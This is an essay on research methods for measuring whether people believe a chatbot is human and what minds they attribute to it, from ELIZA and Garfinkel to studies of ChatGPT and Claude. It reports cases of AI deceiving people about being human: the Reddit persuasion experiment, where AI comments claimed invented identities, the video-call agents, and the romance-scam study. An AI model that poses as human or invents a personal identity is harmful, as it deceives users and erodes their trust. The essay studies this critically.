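An experimenter can also let participants end the conversation early. Telling them to stop when they suspect a machine would turn the study into an identification test, so the experimenter should tell them only that they can leave at any time without losing pay. Those who leave then answer one open question, "Why did you stop?" Many will say they were bored, and some of them may have been bored because their partner seemed mechanical. The leaving times are therefore most useful when compared with those of people who had a human partner.

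Other behaviour can reveal whether people think they are talking to a human. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (2016), Corti and Gillespie found that people were more likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when the researchers presented the other speaker as human. Repair takes effort, which people may think is wasted on a program. Politeness and message length might also reveal belief, although many people say "please" to what they know is a machine.

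Behaviour is a poor guide to what any one person believes, but it can give an estimate for a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to repair 60 per cent of misunderstandings when they know their partner is human and 30 per cent when they know it is a machine. If a third group, which is not told which it has, tries to repair 51 per cent, then about (51 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 70 per cent, of that group believe they are talking to a human. This estimate assumes that people who form a belief on their own behave like people who learned the truth from the experimenter.

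The estimate is also very imprecise. With 100 people in each group and one misunderstanding per person, its standard error is about 21 percentage points. Behaviour is more useful for checking the results of staged questions than for replacing those questions.

### What the Reddit experiment shows

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in Change My View, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure persuasion, but the experiment is also relevant to detection because readers did not know they were in a study. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes a statement saying that the researchers hid the use of AI because disclosing it would have made the study unfeasible. The experiment caused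 an outcry when the community's moderators revealed it in April 2025.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. The system skipped posts that required recent knowledge and assigned the rest at random to one of three kinds of reply. One used only the post, another also used a language model's guesses about the author's age, gender, politics and other traits, and the third came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and a language model picked the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes, typically about 15.

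Many comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and another that wrote "as a Black man". In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience.

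The draft reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, but it doesn't say whether or how anyone searched the replies for such concerns. Silence is also weak evidence in a community whose rules are meant to keep discussion civil, since a reader who suspected a bot could just move on. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* notes that nobody knows how many people the bots interacted with, so it is impossible to calculate what share were fooled.

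The accounts also rarely had to keep up a conversation. The comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were spread over 1,515 discussions, almost always one per discussion. A single polished comment, chosen from 16, gives readers far less evidence than ten minutes of chat.

In the experiment, the people who had started the discussions credited the AI comments with changing their minds in 9 to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of reply, compared with about 3 per cent for ordinary comments. This success at persuasion also does not show that people believed the writers were human, because in the experiments with labelled political messages, an argument was about as persuasive when people knew that an AI had written it.

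The researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because the others were later deleted. They also had no baseline for suspicion, such as how often users accuse real people in the community of being bots. The university told 404 Media that the results will not be published. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the accounts wrote, not how people replied.

The experiment makes it likely that AI comments can circulate in a busy forum for months without users exposing them, but it can't provide a detection rate. Reddit itself had more success than its users. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. A better study of detection would have coders compare the replies to AI comments with the replies to similar human comments, without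 knowing which were which.

### How long belief lasts

In 1962, Weizenbaum suggested a score for game-playing programs. As Shrager quotes it, the score is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by "the length of time they have failed to catch on". It can also measure how long a chatbot keeps people convinced.

Suppose 100 people each chat for ten minutes with a program they take for a human. Forty never suspect anything, and the other 60 become suspicious after four minutes on average. Belief then lasts an average of (40 × 10 + 60 × 4)/100, or 6.4 minutes. Applying Weizenbaum's measure only to the people who were fooled to the end gives 40 per cent of ten minutes, or 4 minutes, which leaves out the time during which the other 60 were fooled. Counting everyone who believed at the start gives 100 per cent of 6.4 minutes.

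Medical researchers calculate the same average when they study how long patients live after a treatment. They draw a survival curve, which here would show the share of participants, *S*(*t*), who still believe after *t* minutes. The average duration of belief in a session of *T* minutes is the area under the curve:

average duration = ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) d*t*.

This is because a horizontal strip can represent each participant, with its length showing how long they believed. Stacked with the longest at the bottom, the strips form the area under the curve.

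The average means little without the session length. The 40 people who never became suspicious might have done so in the eleventh minute, so a 20-minute session could give a much higher figure. Different curves can also have the same area. The average would be the same if all 100 people became suspicious after exactly 6.4 minutes or if 36 became suspicious immediately and 64 never did. In the first case, the program has a flaw that everyone eventually notices, while in the second it fools some people and not others. Experimenters should therefore publish the whole curve, together with one for participants who talked to a person.

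The experimenter can still use the incomplete times of participants who leave because of a bad connection. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each person for as long as they were present. Suppose one of ten participants becomes suspicious after two minutes, two lose their connection after three, and one of the remaining seven becomes suspicious after five. The estimated share who still believe is 9/10 after the first suspicion and 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 per cent, after the second. This works only if the people who left were as likely to become suspicious as those who stayed, which is a reasonable assumption when they lost their connection but a doubtful one when they left out of boredom.

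A standard survival curve also can't show belief returning after it is lost, which can happen when people are talked out of their doubts. When the helpline's counsellors reassured clients that they weren't AI, 534 of 975 clients became less suspicious. An experimenter who expects belief to return should measure the total time each participant believed instead of stopping at the first doubt.

### Finding out when suspicion began

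The hardest part is finding out when a participant became suspicious without prompting the suspicion. A challenge has an exact time, but the doubt behind it may have begun much earlier. In the helpline conversations, 69 per cent of suspicions appeared in the first half of the messages. Participants can also reread the conversation afterwards and mark where they first wondered whether they were talking to a machine, although those who have since learned the answer may think they noticed sooner than they did.

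The second problem probably affected Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*. They recorded 200 video calls, about 11 minutes long on average, between paid participants and AI agents with artificial faces and voices. The participants didn't know beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, and the agents had instructions to present themselves as human. Afterwards the researchers asked how long it had taken them to realise:

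| Time to realise | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| More than 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never realised | 1.0% |

The question stated that the partner was an AI and implied that most participants had noticed, so some may have been reluctant to admit that they hadn't. They probably did notice quickly, though, because the agents took almost four seconds on average to reply and many participants mentioned unnatural movements or voices. An artificial face can evidently reveal that a partner is a machine, which the real face in the echoborg study helped to hide.

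If we take the middle of each range and assume eight minutes for "more than 5 minutes", belief lasted about half a minute on average. The eight people who took more than five minutes or never realised account for nearly three-quarters of that average. Because a few slow participants can raise the average so much, experimenters should also report the median, which here is under ten seconds.

The safest way to find out when people become suspicious is to question each person only once, after the conversation, so that no earlier question can cause their doubts. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to conversations of, say, 2, 5, 10 or 20 minutes, then questions them in stages. The share of believers in each group gives one point on a curve of belief over time. With 100 people per group, each share has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This method shows how belief falls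 among participants overall, but not whether each person lost it suddenly or gradually. To test Weizenbaum's idea of a collapse, the experimenter would also need the marked conversations, despite the problem of hindsight.

### Conversations that last for days

Few tests last much longer than five minutes. The San Diego researchers' longer test took 15 minutes and the Finnish games took up to 100, but the judges in both knew they were looking for a machine.

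Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, in which criminals build trust by text message for weeks before asking for money. For seven days, 22 participants texted two partners they thought were both people, but one was a language model set up to imitate the way people text. Participants trusted the model significantly more than the human partner, and 46 per cent did what the model asked, compared with 18 per cent who did what the human asked.

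Gressel and colleagues gave participants no reason to look for a machine. The trust and compliance figures make it unlikely that most participants spent the week thinking they were texting a program. But these figures don't measure belief directly, since people can trust and obey a partner they know to be a machine. A group of 22 is also too small to estimate the rate of suspicion precisely. Even if nobody in a group that size became suspicious, the true share could be as high as 13 per cent.

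To seem human over a week, a partner also has to remember earlier conversations and reply at believable hours, neither of which matters in a ten-minute chat. An experimenter could vary these features separately, for instance by making some partners forget earlier conversations and others answer instantly at three in the morning. The experimenter could then compare how long participants in each group keep believing their partner is human.

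## Finding out what people believe about a partner they know is a machine

Weizenbaum also wanted to know what participants come to believe about a partner they know from the start is a machine. The experimenter doesn't have to deceive anyone about who is answering, but the results are harder to score than right-or-wrong guesses about whether a partner is human, because a statement like "it understands me" can mean several things.

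Someone who types "Thank you, you really understand me" to a chatbot may have forgotten or never believed that it is a machine, may think that the machine understands, may be polite out of habit, or may be playing along. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) separates what people say about a chatbot from the attitude behind it. "ChatGPT is conscious" attributes consciousness directly and "it cares" does so indirectly, but people can say either sentence without believing it. Each possibility needs its own measure:

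| What the experimenter wants to know | Suitable measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the participant think a human is answering? | Staged questions after the conversation | Ratings of how humanlike the partner seems |
| Does the participant think the program understands or feels? | Separate ratings of abilities and feelings, and paid predictions of what the program can do | Remarks made during the conversation |
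| Does the participant treat the program politely? | Behaviour in two situations that differ only in whether politeness is called for | Asking people whether they are polite |
| Is the participant enjoying a pretence? | Questions about the partner "in the conversation" and then "in reality" | Long or intimate conversations |

Paying participants for correct predictions can show whether they believe what they say about a program or are only pretending. Suppose a participant says that ELIZA understood her account of a quarrel with her sister. The experimenter offers her a dollar if she correctly predicts whether the program could correctly answer who started it. She should bet that it can if she thinks it understood, and that it can't if she was playing along. This method can't test whether she believes the program has feelings, because no reply would settle whether it does.

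Common questionnaires blur these distinctions. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) prints a version of the Godspeed questionnaire in which people rate a chatbot from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. Averaging these ratings would hide the difference between someone who finds a chatbot's sentences natural and someone who thinks it is conscious.

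### The secretary and the "young lady"

The most famous evidence on this question is a story Weizenbaum told at least twice about his secretary. In 1967 he wrote that she knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

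Weizenbaum tells almost the same story in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but draws a much more alarming conclusion. He now uses it to show how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer. In another passage from the book, quoted by Berry and Ciston, he writes that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He gives no new facts about the secretary to justify the stronger language, and neither account describes what she typed. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, nevertheless describes her as confiding sensitive personal problems.

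Her request shows that she wanted privacy. She may have felt that the program understood her, but most people would also object to their employer watching them write a diary, which they don't think understands them. She may also have been following Weizenbaum's usual instruction to act as if she were talking to a psychiatrist, whom patients normally see alone. The story is therefore good evidence only that a person can want privacy while typing to what she knows is a program.

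An experimenter could test whether ELIZA's replies lead people to ask for privacy. Some participants would talk to ELIZA about a personal problem and others would write about one on a blank page, all with a researcher sitting beside them. If both groups asked the researcher to leave equally often, ELIZA's replies would not explain the requests.

Later writers have often assumed that the secretary was the "young lady" in the published sample conversation, whose boyfriend made her come there. Berry and Ciston found no proof that they were the same person, and speculate that both women may be composites of several users. In an August 2024 update, they wrote that they were now fairly certain of the secretary's name.

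The conversation exists in several versions. In one from 22 March 1965, when ELIZA expresses sympathy, the woman answers "He's right. I am unhappy", and soon afterwards hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper she answers "It's true. I am unhappy", adds that she needs help, and hopes to get along with her mother, whom the 1965 version never mentions. Berry and Ciston also found copies with handwritten edits.

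These changes to the woman's lines matter because her lines are the only evidence of how she interpreted the replies. "He's right" agrees with the boyfriend, while "It's true" could be an answer to ELIZA, so even this small change makes her seem more involved with the program. We can't tell from the published conversation what a user believed, only what ELIZA's rules could produce.

Pruijt calls the published information about ELIZA's effect on users anecdotal, and doubts even the story of the vice president at the teletype because it relies so much on coincidence. He also lists others' explanations for the ELIZA effect, including users' technical inexperience, a general tendency to see human qualities in things, and the ability to suspend disbelief. People who suspend disbelief aren't mistaken about what is real. For example, people who cry at a play don't think that the actor has died,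 and some of ELIZA's users may have enjoyed their conversations in the same way.

### A computer called CARL

A controlled experiment in *Human-computer interaction* (Quintanar, Crowell and colleagues, 1982) shows how a program can seem more human without making people think a human is there. The researchers wrote a program called DIALOGUE that let them change the style of a computer's messages while keeping the task the same. Twenty-six students studied a textbook chapter on psychotherapy and took two quizzes on it at a terminal.

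For some students, the computer introduced itself as CARL, called them by their first names, referred to itself as "I" and paused between remarks. It told them it was busy with other things and asked them to "ring my doorbell" by pressing a key. It described the terminal as a dumb machine, "unlike you and me". The other students used a "Mechanical Teaching-Aid" that gave them a number, accepted only numbers as answers to its questions, and responded to a yes with "Affirmation registered".

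The students rated CARL as more human but less honest. They also did better on both quizzes with CARL and spent longer thinking about the questions. But they were no more likely to suspect that a hidden person was writing the messages, and suspicion was low in both groups. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in suspicion, but students clearly didn't need to believe in a hidden human to rate CARL as more human.

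Quintanar and colleagues suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which would explain why CARL seemed less honest. The students may also have noticed that some of what CARL told them was untrue, such as its remark about a doorbell. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two styles differed in names, pronouns, pauses, emotion and which answers they accepted.

### Politeness towards computers

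People can also follow social rules with a machine without believing anything false about it. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people do this automatically, a theory known as Computers Are Social Actors. They distinguished this automatic behavior from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that something nonhuman has human qualities. On their account, experienced computer users who know that a computer has no feelings will still be polite to it.

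Their best-known experiment, published in 1994, relied on people's tendency to be kinder about an interviewer's work when the interviewer asks them directly than when someone else asks. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, but each group had only about ten students.

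Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with the original scripts and 132 people in the Netherlands. The average was 5.7 in both groups. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. So the replication rules out an effect as large as the original, but not a small one.

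Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. The 1994 students mostly used computers for word processing and email, so a computer that commented on their work would have been unusual. But this explanation is too flexible to be very convincing, because Heyselaar counts a 2005 voice navigation system as new enough to produce the effect and a 2003 text chatbot as too familiar.

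Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. This would fit the averages, which are both close to the 1994 rating from students who used the same computer. However, comparisons between students in different countries nearly 30 years apart are weak evidence. Participants could also rate the tutor on paper, as a third group did in the original study, to see whether the ratings drop when no computer receives them.

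The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* lists several effects besides politeness that Nass and others reported, such as people preferring computers that flatter them and cooperating more with a computer on their own colour-coded team. Heyselaar did not retest these. More recent work on robots also casts doubt on the theory. In *One size fits all?*, participants did not treat robots as considerately as they treated people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

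An experimenter could adapt the 1994 design by having people rate a chatbot either in the same chat or on a separate form. Higher ratings in the chat would suggest politeness, but they wouldn't show that people think the chatbot has feelings to hurt.

### Attributing thoughts and feelings to ChatGPT

When researchers ask people directly about language models, the answers depend heavily on whether the question is about thinking or feeling. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming published a survey of 300 Americans. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, two-thirds thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it.

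A later study shows how little "some degree" may mean. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. Only 43 per cent chose 1, so most participants could be said to have attributed some consciousness to it, but the median rating was 6. Someone who chose 3 may have meant that ChatGPT is very slightly conscious, or that it almost certainly isn't conscious. Asking separately how conscious it is and how sure the participant is would distinguish the two.

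The same participants rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. The average was 59 for those related to intelligence, such as planning and remembering, but 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and happiness. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) found a similar split among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience.

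Colombatto and colleagues also tested something close to Weizenbaum's fear that people who think a machine understands will trust its judgment. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed the advice much more often. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but if anything they followed its advice slightly less.

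This supports part of Weizenbaum's conjecture, since people who believed that the machine can reason and know things also tended to trust it more. But feelings don't matter for population figures, and the link might be different for advice about a divorce. The results are also correlations, so good experiences with ChatGPT's answers could have made people both trust it and call it intelligent.

These surveys mostly measure beliefs that people bring with them, whereas Weizenbaum asked what people come to believe through conversation. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) addresses his question more directly. It reports four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, which found that even brief exposure can increase how much of a mind people attribute to them. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a thesis by Jacobs (2025), reports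 that lonelier people attributed more feeling to language models, but not more ability to think and act, and that the link with loneliness depended on earlier exposure to the models.

A high rating is not always an example of the ELIZA effect. Experimenters have an agreed standard for calling a participant's rating of ELIZA too high, but they have none for a language model, because researchers disagree about how much it understands and whether it could be conscious. Paid predictions avoid part of this problem because the experimenter can check them against the program's performance.

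### Which replies suggest a conscious mind

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of a reply that make a language model seem conscious. They took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus and rated each for eight features, including empathy, logical reasoning, fluency and knowledge. They then told 123 South Koreans that an AI had written the passages and asked them to rate how conscious it seemed in each.

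A separate statistical model for each person estimated which features went with higher or lower ratings. For 82 people, the features predicted the ratings better than chance. The AI seemed more conscious to 39 of them in passages where it reflected on itself, and to 35 in passages where it expressed its own emotions. It seemed less conscious to 39 in passages that displayed a lot of knowledge. People also differed considerably in how they responded to some features. Fluent language, for instance, raised the ratings in one group and lowered them in another.

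*AI and Consciousness* (2026), a commentary, describes the result for knowledge as surprising because psychologists usually treat competence as a humanlike quality. But the participants may have taken knowledge as a sign of a machine, as some judges in identification tests did.

The study can't show that any feature caused the ratings, because the passages differed in many ways. For example, passages that mention the AI's feelings are more likely to be about the AI than passages full of facts. A stronger test would compare the same answer with and without one added sentence, such as "I find this question unsettling". If participants rated the longer version as more conscious, the added sentence must have caused the difference. The experimenter would also need a version with a neutral sentence of the same length, to check whether length alone changed the ratings.

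After participants had read 99 passages, Kang and colleagues asked them how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. Only 9 per cent gave the lowest of five ratings and 15 per cent gave the highest. These ratings seem far higher than the American ratings of ChatGPT, but many of the passages may have encouraged participants to think the model was conscious. Asking the same question before the first passage would have shown how much the reading changed their minds.

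### Testing whether an explanation dispels the magic

Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by claiming that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains its workings plainly enough. His secretary seems to be a counterexample, though she may not have understood the program despite watching him write it for months. An experimenter can test the claim by measuring what people believe about a program before and after it is explained to them.

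Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came close in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialised knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. One video explained how language models generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third as possible companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

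The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups combined. Explaining the mechanism did not significantly change the rating. These results fit the earlier finding that a statement about an AI's motives can change how people judge it, but they do not support Weizenbaum's claim. Stone's study does not support it either, since news stories that described language models in computational rather than human terms made no difference to how much of a mind people attributed to ChatGPT.

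Explaining how a language model works may not have been able to lower ratings of emotional capacities, such as having feelings, by much, because they averaged only 1.62 outside the companion group. Ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 4.47 and could easily have fallen. But these capacities included doing computations and remembering things, and learning how a language model works gives people no reason to deny that it computes.

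People who watched the explanation did feel more positive about language models than those who watched nothing. In a follow-up with 604 people nine months later, it made participants less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. Explaining a program may therefore make people more careful with its output without changing what kind of mind they think it has, which would address much of what worried Weizenbaum.

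Chen and colleagues compared different groups, so they couldn't tell whether any one person's beliefs changed. In *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021) questioned the same people twice. Forty-seven students, aged 11 to 18, spent five two-and-a-half-hour sessions learning how conversational AI works and programming new abilities for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The students rated Alexa from 1 to 7 at the start of the second day and again at the end of the last day.

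After the workshop, the students' average rating of Alexa's intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0, and their average rating of how close they felt to it rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Their ratings of how alive and how humanlike it was did not change significantly. Learning how Alexa worked evidently didn't make it less impressive to them. However, the workshop had no comparison group, and a week of making games and jokes with Alexa might have made the students feel closer to it whatever they learned. They had also discovered what it could do, so they may have had good reason to rate its intelligence higher.

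Kang and colleagues found that people who knew more about language models rated consciousness in Claude as more likely, with a correlation of 0.34. Frequent chatbot users also gave higher ratings. People who find chatbots fascinating may both read about them and see minds in them, so the correlation doesn't show that knowledge makes people rate consciousness as more likely. But if knowledge reliably removed the belief, we would expect a negative correlation.

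None of these studies explained a program as thoroughly as Weizenbaum had in mind. A general account of how a language model predicts words doesn't tell participants why it gave them a particular answer. ELIZA is better for testing the claim because an experimenter can trace every reply to a rule. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Participants talk to ELIZA for ten minutes, knowing that it is a program. They rate how well it understood them, from 0 to 100, and make paid predictions about what it can do.
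2. Half of them go through their own conversation with the experimenter, who shows which rule produced each reply. The others spend the same time learning about the history of the program.
3. Everyone passes or fails a short quiz on how ELIZA works, then repeats the ratings and makes new predictions.
4. Everyone talks to ELIZA again and rates it a third time.

Suppose the average rating falls from 40 to 15 after the explanation and from 40 to 30 after the history lesson. The explanation then accounts for 15 points of the 25-point drop, and the other 10 might come from boredom or second thoughts. If the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and each group has 100 people, the standard error of the 15-point difference is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or about 2.8 points.

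Participants who have just heard that ELIZA is only a set of rules know which answer the experimenter expects, so their ratings may fall further than their beliefs. The paid predictions check for this, because participants earn money only for correct predictions. The second conversation tests whether the effect of the explanation lasts. A participant could give ELIZA a rating of 5 after the explanation and 30 after another ten minutes of typing, even though she could still say which rule produced each reply.

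## Reading transcripts for how people make sense of replies

A transcript may show what happened during a conversation, which a participant's ratings of the program before and after do not. Each message a participant types is evidence of how they interpreted the previous reply. Someone who responds to "Please go on" with more detail has treated it as encouragement, while someone who types "Go on with what?" has found it unclear.

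The sociologist Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis in the 1960s, argued that every turn in a conversation shows how the speaker understood the previous one and can change what earlier turns meant. An experimenter who reads a transcript turn by turn can see participants make sense of an odd reply, try to repair a misunderstanding, or give up. A final verdict of "human" doesn't distinguish a participant who noticed nothing odd from one who explained away ten odd replies. Weizenbaum's theory predicts that only the second participant's belief is close to collapsing.

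### The counsellor who answered at random

Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who later altered chatbot scripts, spent two decades studying how people make sense of answers that have nothing to do with their questions. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, trace these experiments back to 1946, when Garfinkel was teaching in Atlanta. Garfinkel (2019), in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, described the best-known version. (The paper dates from 1959, but the full text came out only sixty years later.)

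Garfinkel told ten undergraduates that the psychiatry department was exploring new ways of giving people advice. Each student described a serious personal problem to a "counsellor" in the next room and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor was really an experimenter, who paused and then gave the next answer in a series set beforehand from a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom, supposedly so that the counsellor couldn't hear, and recorded a comment.

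The paper prints two of the sessions in full. One student asked whether to keep dating a girl of another religion, since his father seemed to disapprove. The other was struggling with physics and asked whether to change subject. Both got the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. The first student heard sensible advice about handling his family, and the second concluded that he wouldn't get a degree. The difference must have come from the students, since these answers were identical.

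The students' comments show how they made sense of the replies. The first student asked whether he should keep dating the girl if his father approved only because he wanted to be a good dad. He expected a no, got a yes, and decided that the counsellor was perhaps "not quite aware of my dad". Later he asked whether to tell his future children about their parents' religious difference or let them believe there had never been one. The answer was no. He agreed and said the children should be told, so he had applied the "no" only to the second half of his question.

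The counsellor gave the second student contradictory answers, saying first that he could improve his study habits and later that he couldn't develop good ones. The student then asked whether, on that basis, the counsellor still believed he could get a physics degree. The counsellor had earlier said he could, but now said no, which sounded like a consequence of the bad study habits. Other students explained such contradictions by deciding that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had changed his mind.

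None of the ten students had difficulty finishing the session or summarising the advice. With so small a sample, though, as many as 26 per cent of people could have difficulty.

Some students suspected a trick. While they did, the answers stopped sounding like answers to them and they became unwilling to continue. But Garfinkel found that they had trouble staying suspicious. Their suspicions faded when an answer made good sense, especially if it agreed with what they already wanted to do. He didn't report how many students became suspicious. A questionnaire at the end could easily have missed doubts that came and went.

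### A chatbot that ignores its input

A programmer could replace Garfinkel's counsellor with a few lines of code that ignore the question and print the next yes or no on a list. This would be about the simplest chatbot possible; ELIZA at least makes some use of what the participant types. The student had to supply any connection between the question and the counsellor's answer, beyond the fact that a yes-or-no question got a yes or no.

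The instructions made this much easier by limiting students to yes-or-no questions, so that every reply was at least a possible answer. If a student had asked, "What should I say to my father?", a "no" would have exposed the deception. Weizenbaum's instruction to play a psychiatrist's patient later helped DOCTOR in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows only how much sense people can find in answers that suit the form of their questions.

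The recorded comments were the experiment's best feature because they captured each interpretation before the next answer could change it. But being asked to comment may have led students to interpret answers they would otherwise have let pass. Eisenmann and colleagues write that participants in Garfinkel's experiments were often more satisfied with random answers, because they had put more work into understanding them. The 1959 experiment can't support that comparison, because every student got random answers rather than considered ones. A new version could give half the students a real counsellor's answers and ask only half of each group to comment.

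### Garfinkel's work with ELIZA and LYRIC

In 1966 Garfinkel and Sacks asked the US Air Force to fund research that included conversations between people and computers. In the proposal, which Eisenmann and colleagues quote, Garfinkel noted that conversational programs all seemed to be judged by whether the user found the exchange "reasonable, plausible or credible". He wanted to find out how users decided that.

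He thought it an advantage that the rules behind the machine's replies "are available to the analyst". If the experimenter knows that ELIZA printed "Please go on" because it found no keyword, then any patience or curiosity the participant hears in the reply must have come from the participant. The experimenter can't know this about a human partner's reply.

Garfinkel suggested varying the instructions and whether participants believed their partner was a human or a machine, much as Weizenbaum did the same year. Garfinkel also suggested varying whether replies appeared one at a time or as a growing record of the conversation. Weizenbaum didn't mention this in his questions, but it could matter a great deal because participants who can reread earlier lines are more likely to notice repetition.

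Garfinkel spent 1967 and 1968 at Harvard, where he discussed ELIZA with the hospital psychiatrists who were using it. In a meeting recorded on 25 March 1968, he said that one could state exactly what ELIZA did to any text, but that the program furnished only "one half" of the exchange. He said nobody could understand what it was doing "until you get the other violinist". For example, ELIZA's rule explains why it printed "Please go on", but whether that reply served as encouragement or as an evasion depends on what the participant typed just before and after it.

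Back in Los Angeles, Garfinkel and his student Korn began using the teaching program LYRIC and wrote the altered scripts described earlier. Fifteen runs from 1969 survive. In one of them, Garfinkel typed little except hesitations. When he typed "Well", the program replied that it understood perfectly, and when he typed "Um", it asked whether he had always felt that way. When he typed that he knew what he wanted to say and then paused again, it replied that its opinion wasn't important and printed "MACHINE DOWN".

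Several runs ended with a message that apparently meant the program had crashed or shut itself down. In another, Korn typed the words of a Beatles song until the program replied that it had to return control to its supervisor. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that Garfinkel wanted such breakdowns because they exposed what normally keeps a conversation going. For instance, someone who hears "Um" usually waits because it signals that more is coming, but LYRIC treated it as a finished turn.

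These runs are weak evidence about ordinary users. The only identified typists are Garfinkel and Korn, who knew how the program worked and were often trying to cause trouble. The runs probably stopped when a request for more funding failed, and Garfinkel never published the work. His notes from the time are brief, so Eisenmann and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the reasoning behind the runs.

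### Delusion or ordinary conversation?

Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Eisenmann and colleagues draw on Garfinkel to dispute this, arguing that people who find meaning in ELIZA's replies use the same methods as in any conversation. They assume that their partner is competent until proven otherwise, let small oddities pass, and wait for later replies to clarify earlier ones. On this view, the meaning they arrive at is a real product of the exchange, not an illusion.

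Garfinkel and Weizenbaum never quite had this argument, at least in the surviving record. Garfinkel made his remarks about the violinist eight years before Weizenbaum's remark about delusion, and in the same recording he credits Weizenbaum with showing that there was no mystery inside the program. They also largely agreed on how people come to find ELIZA convincing. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum had already attributed this to the speaker, who assumes that the partner has knowledge and purpose. In a later interview quoted by Shrager, he compared the effect to talk at a cocktail party, where people give suitable replies to things they haven't fully understood. He called this "a very necessary mechanism" and said it was "not cheating."

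Whether the participants end up mistaken is still disputed, and Garfinkel's experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. The student with the disapproving father did work out a way of approaching his parents, even though the answers were random. But he also believed, falsely, that the counsellor had been "fully meditating over these situations". Ordinary ways of making sense of replies can therefore produce false beliefs.

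"Delusional" is still too strong if people give up the belief once they learn the truth. Garfinkel reports that the students were intensely chagrined to learn of the deception, and that most then stressed the method's inadequacies. The experiment proposed earlier, in which participants learn which rule produced each of ELIZA's replies, would apply the same test to a chatbot. If they still bet money that it had understood them, Weizenbaum's description would look more accurate.

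An experimenter can also test whether people interpret replies the same way when they have no false belief about the machine. Eisenmann and colleagues mention Lucy Suchman's recordings of people using a photocopier, who treated its pauses as meaningful although they knew it was a machine. With a chatbot, the experimenter could compare participants who correctly predict what the program can't do with those who overestimate it. If both groups explain away odd replies equally often, doing so doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. If mainly the second group does it, the mistaken belief is probably either part of the cause or a result.

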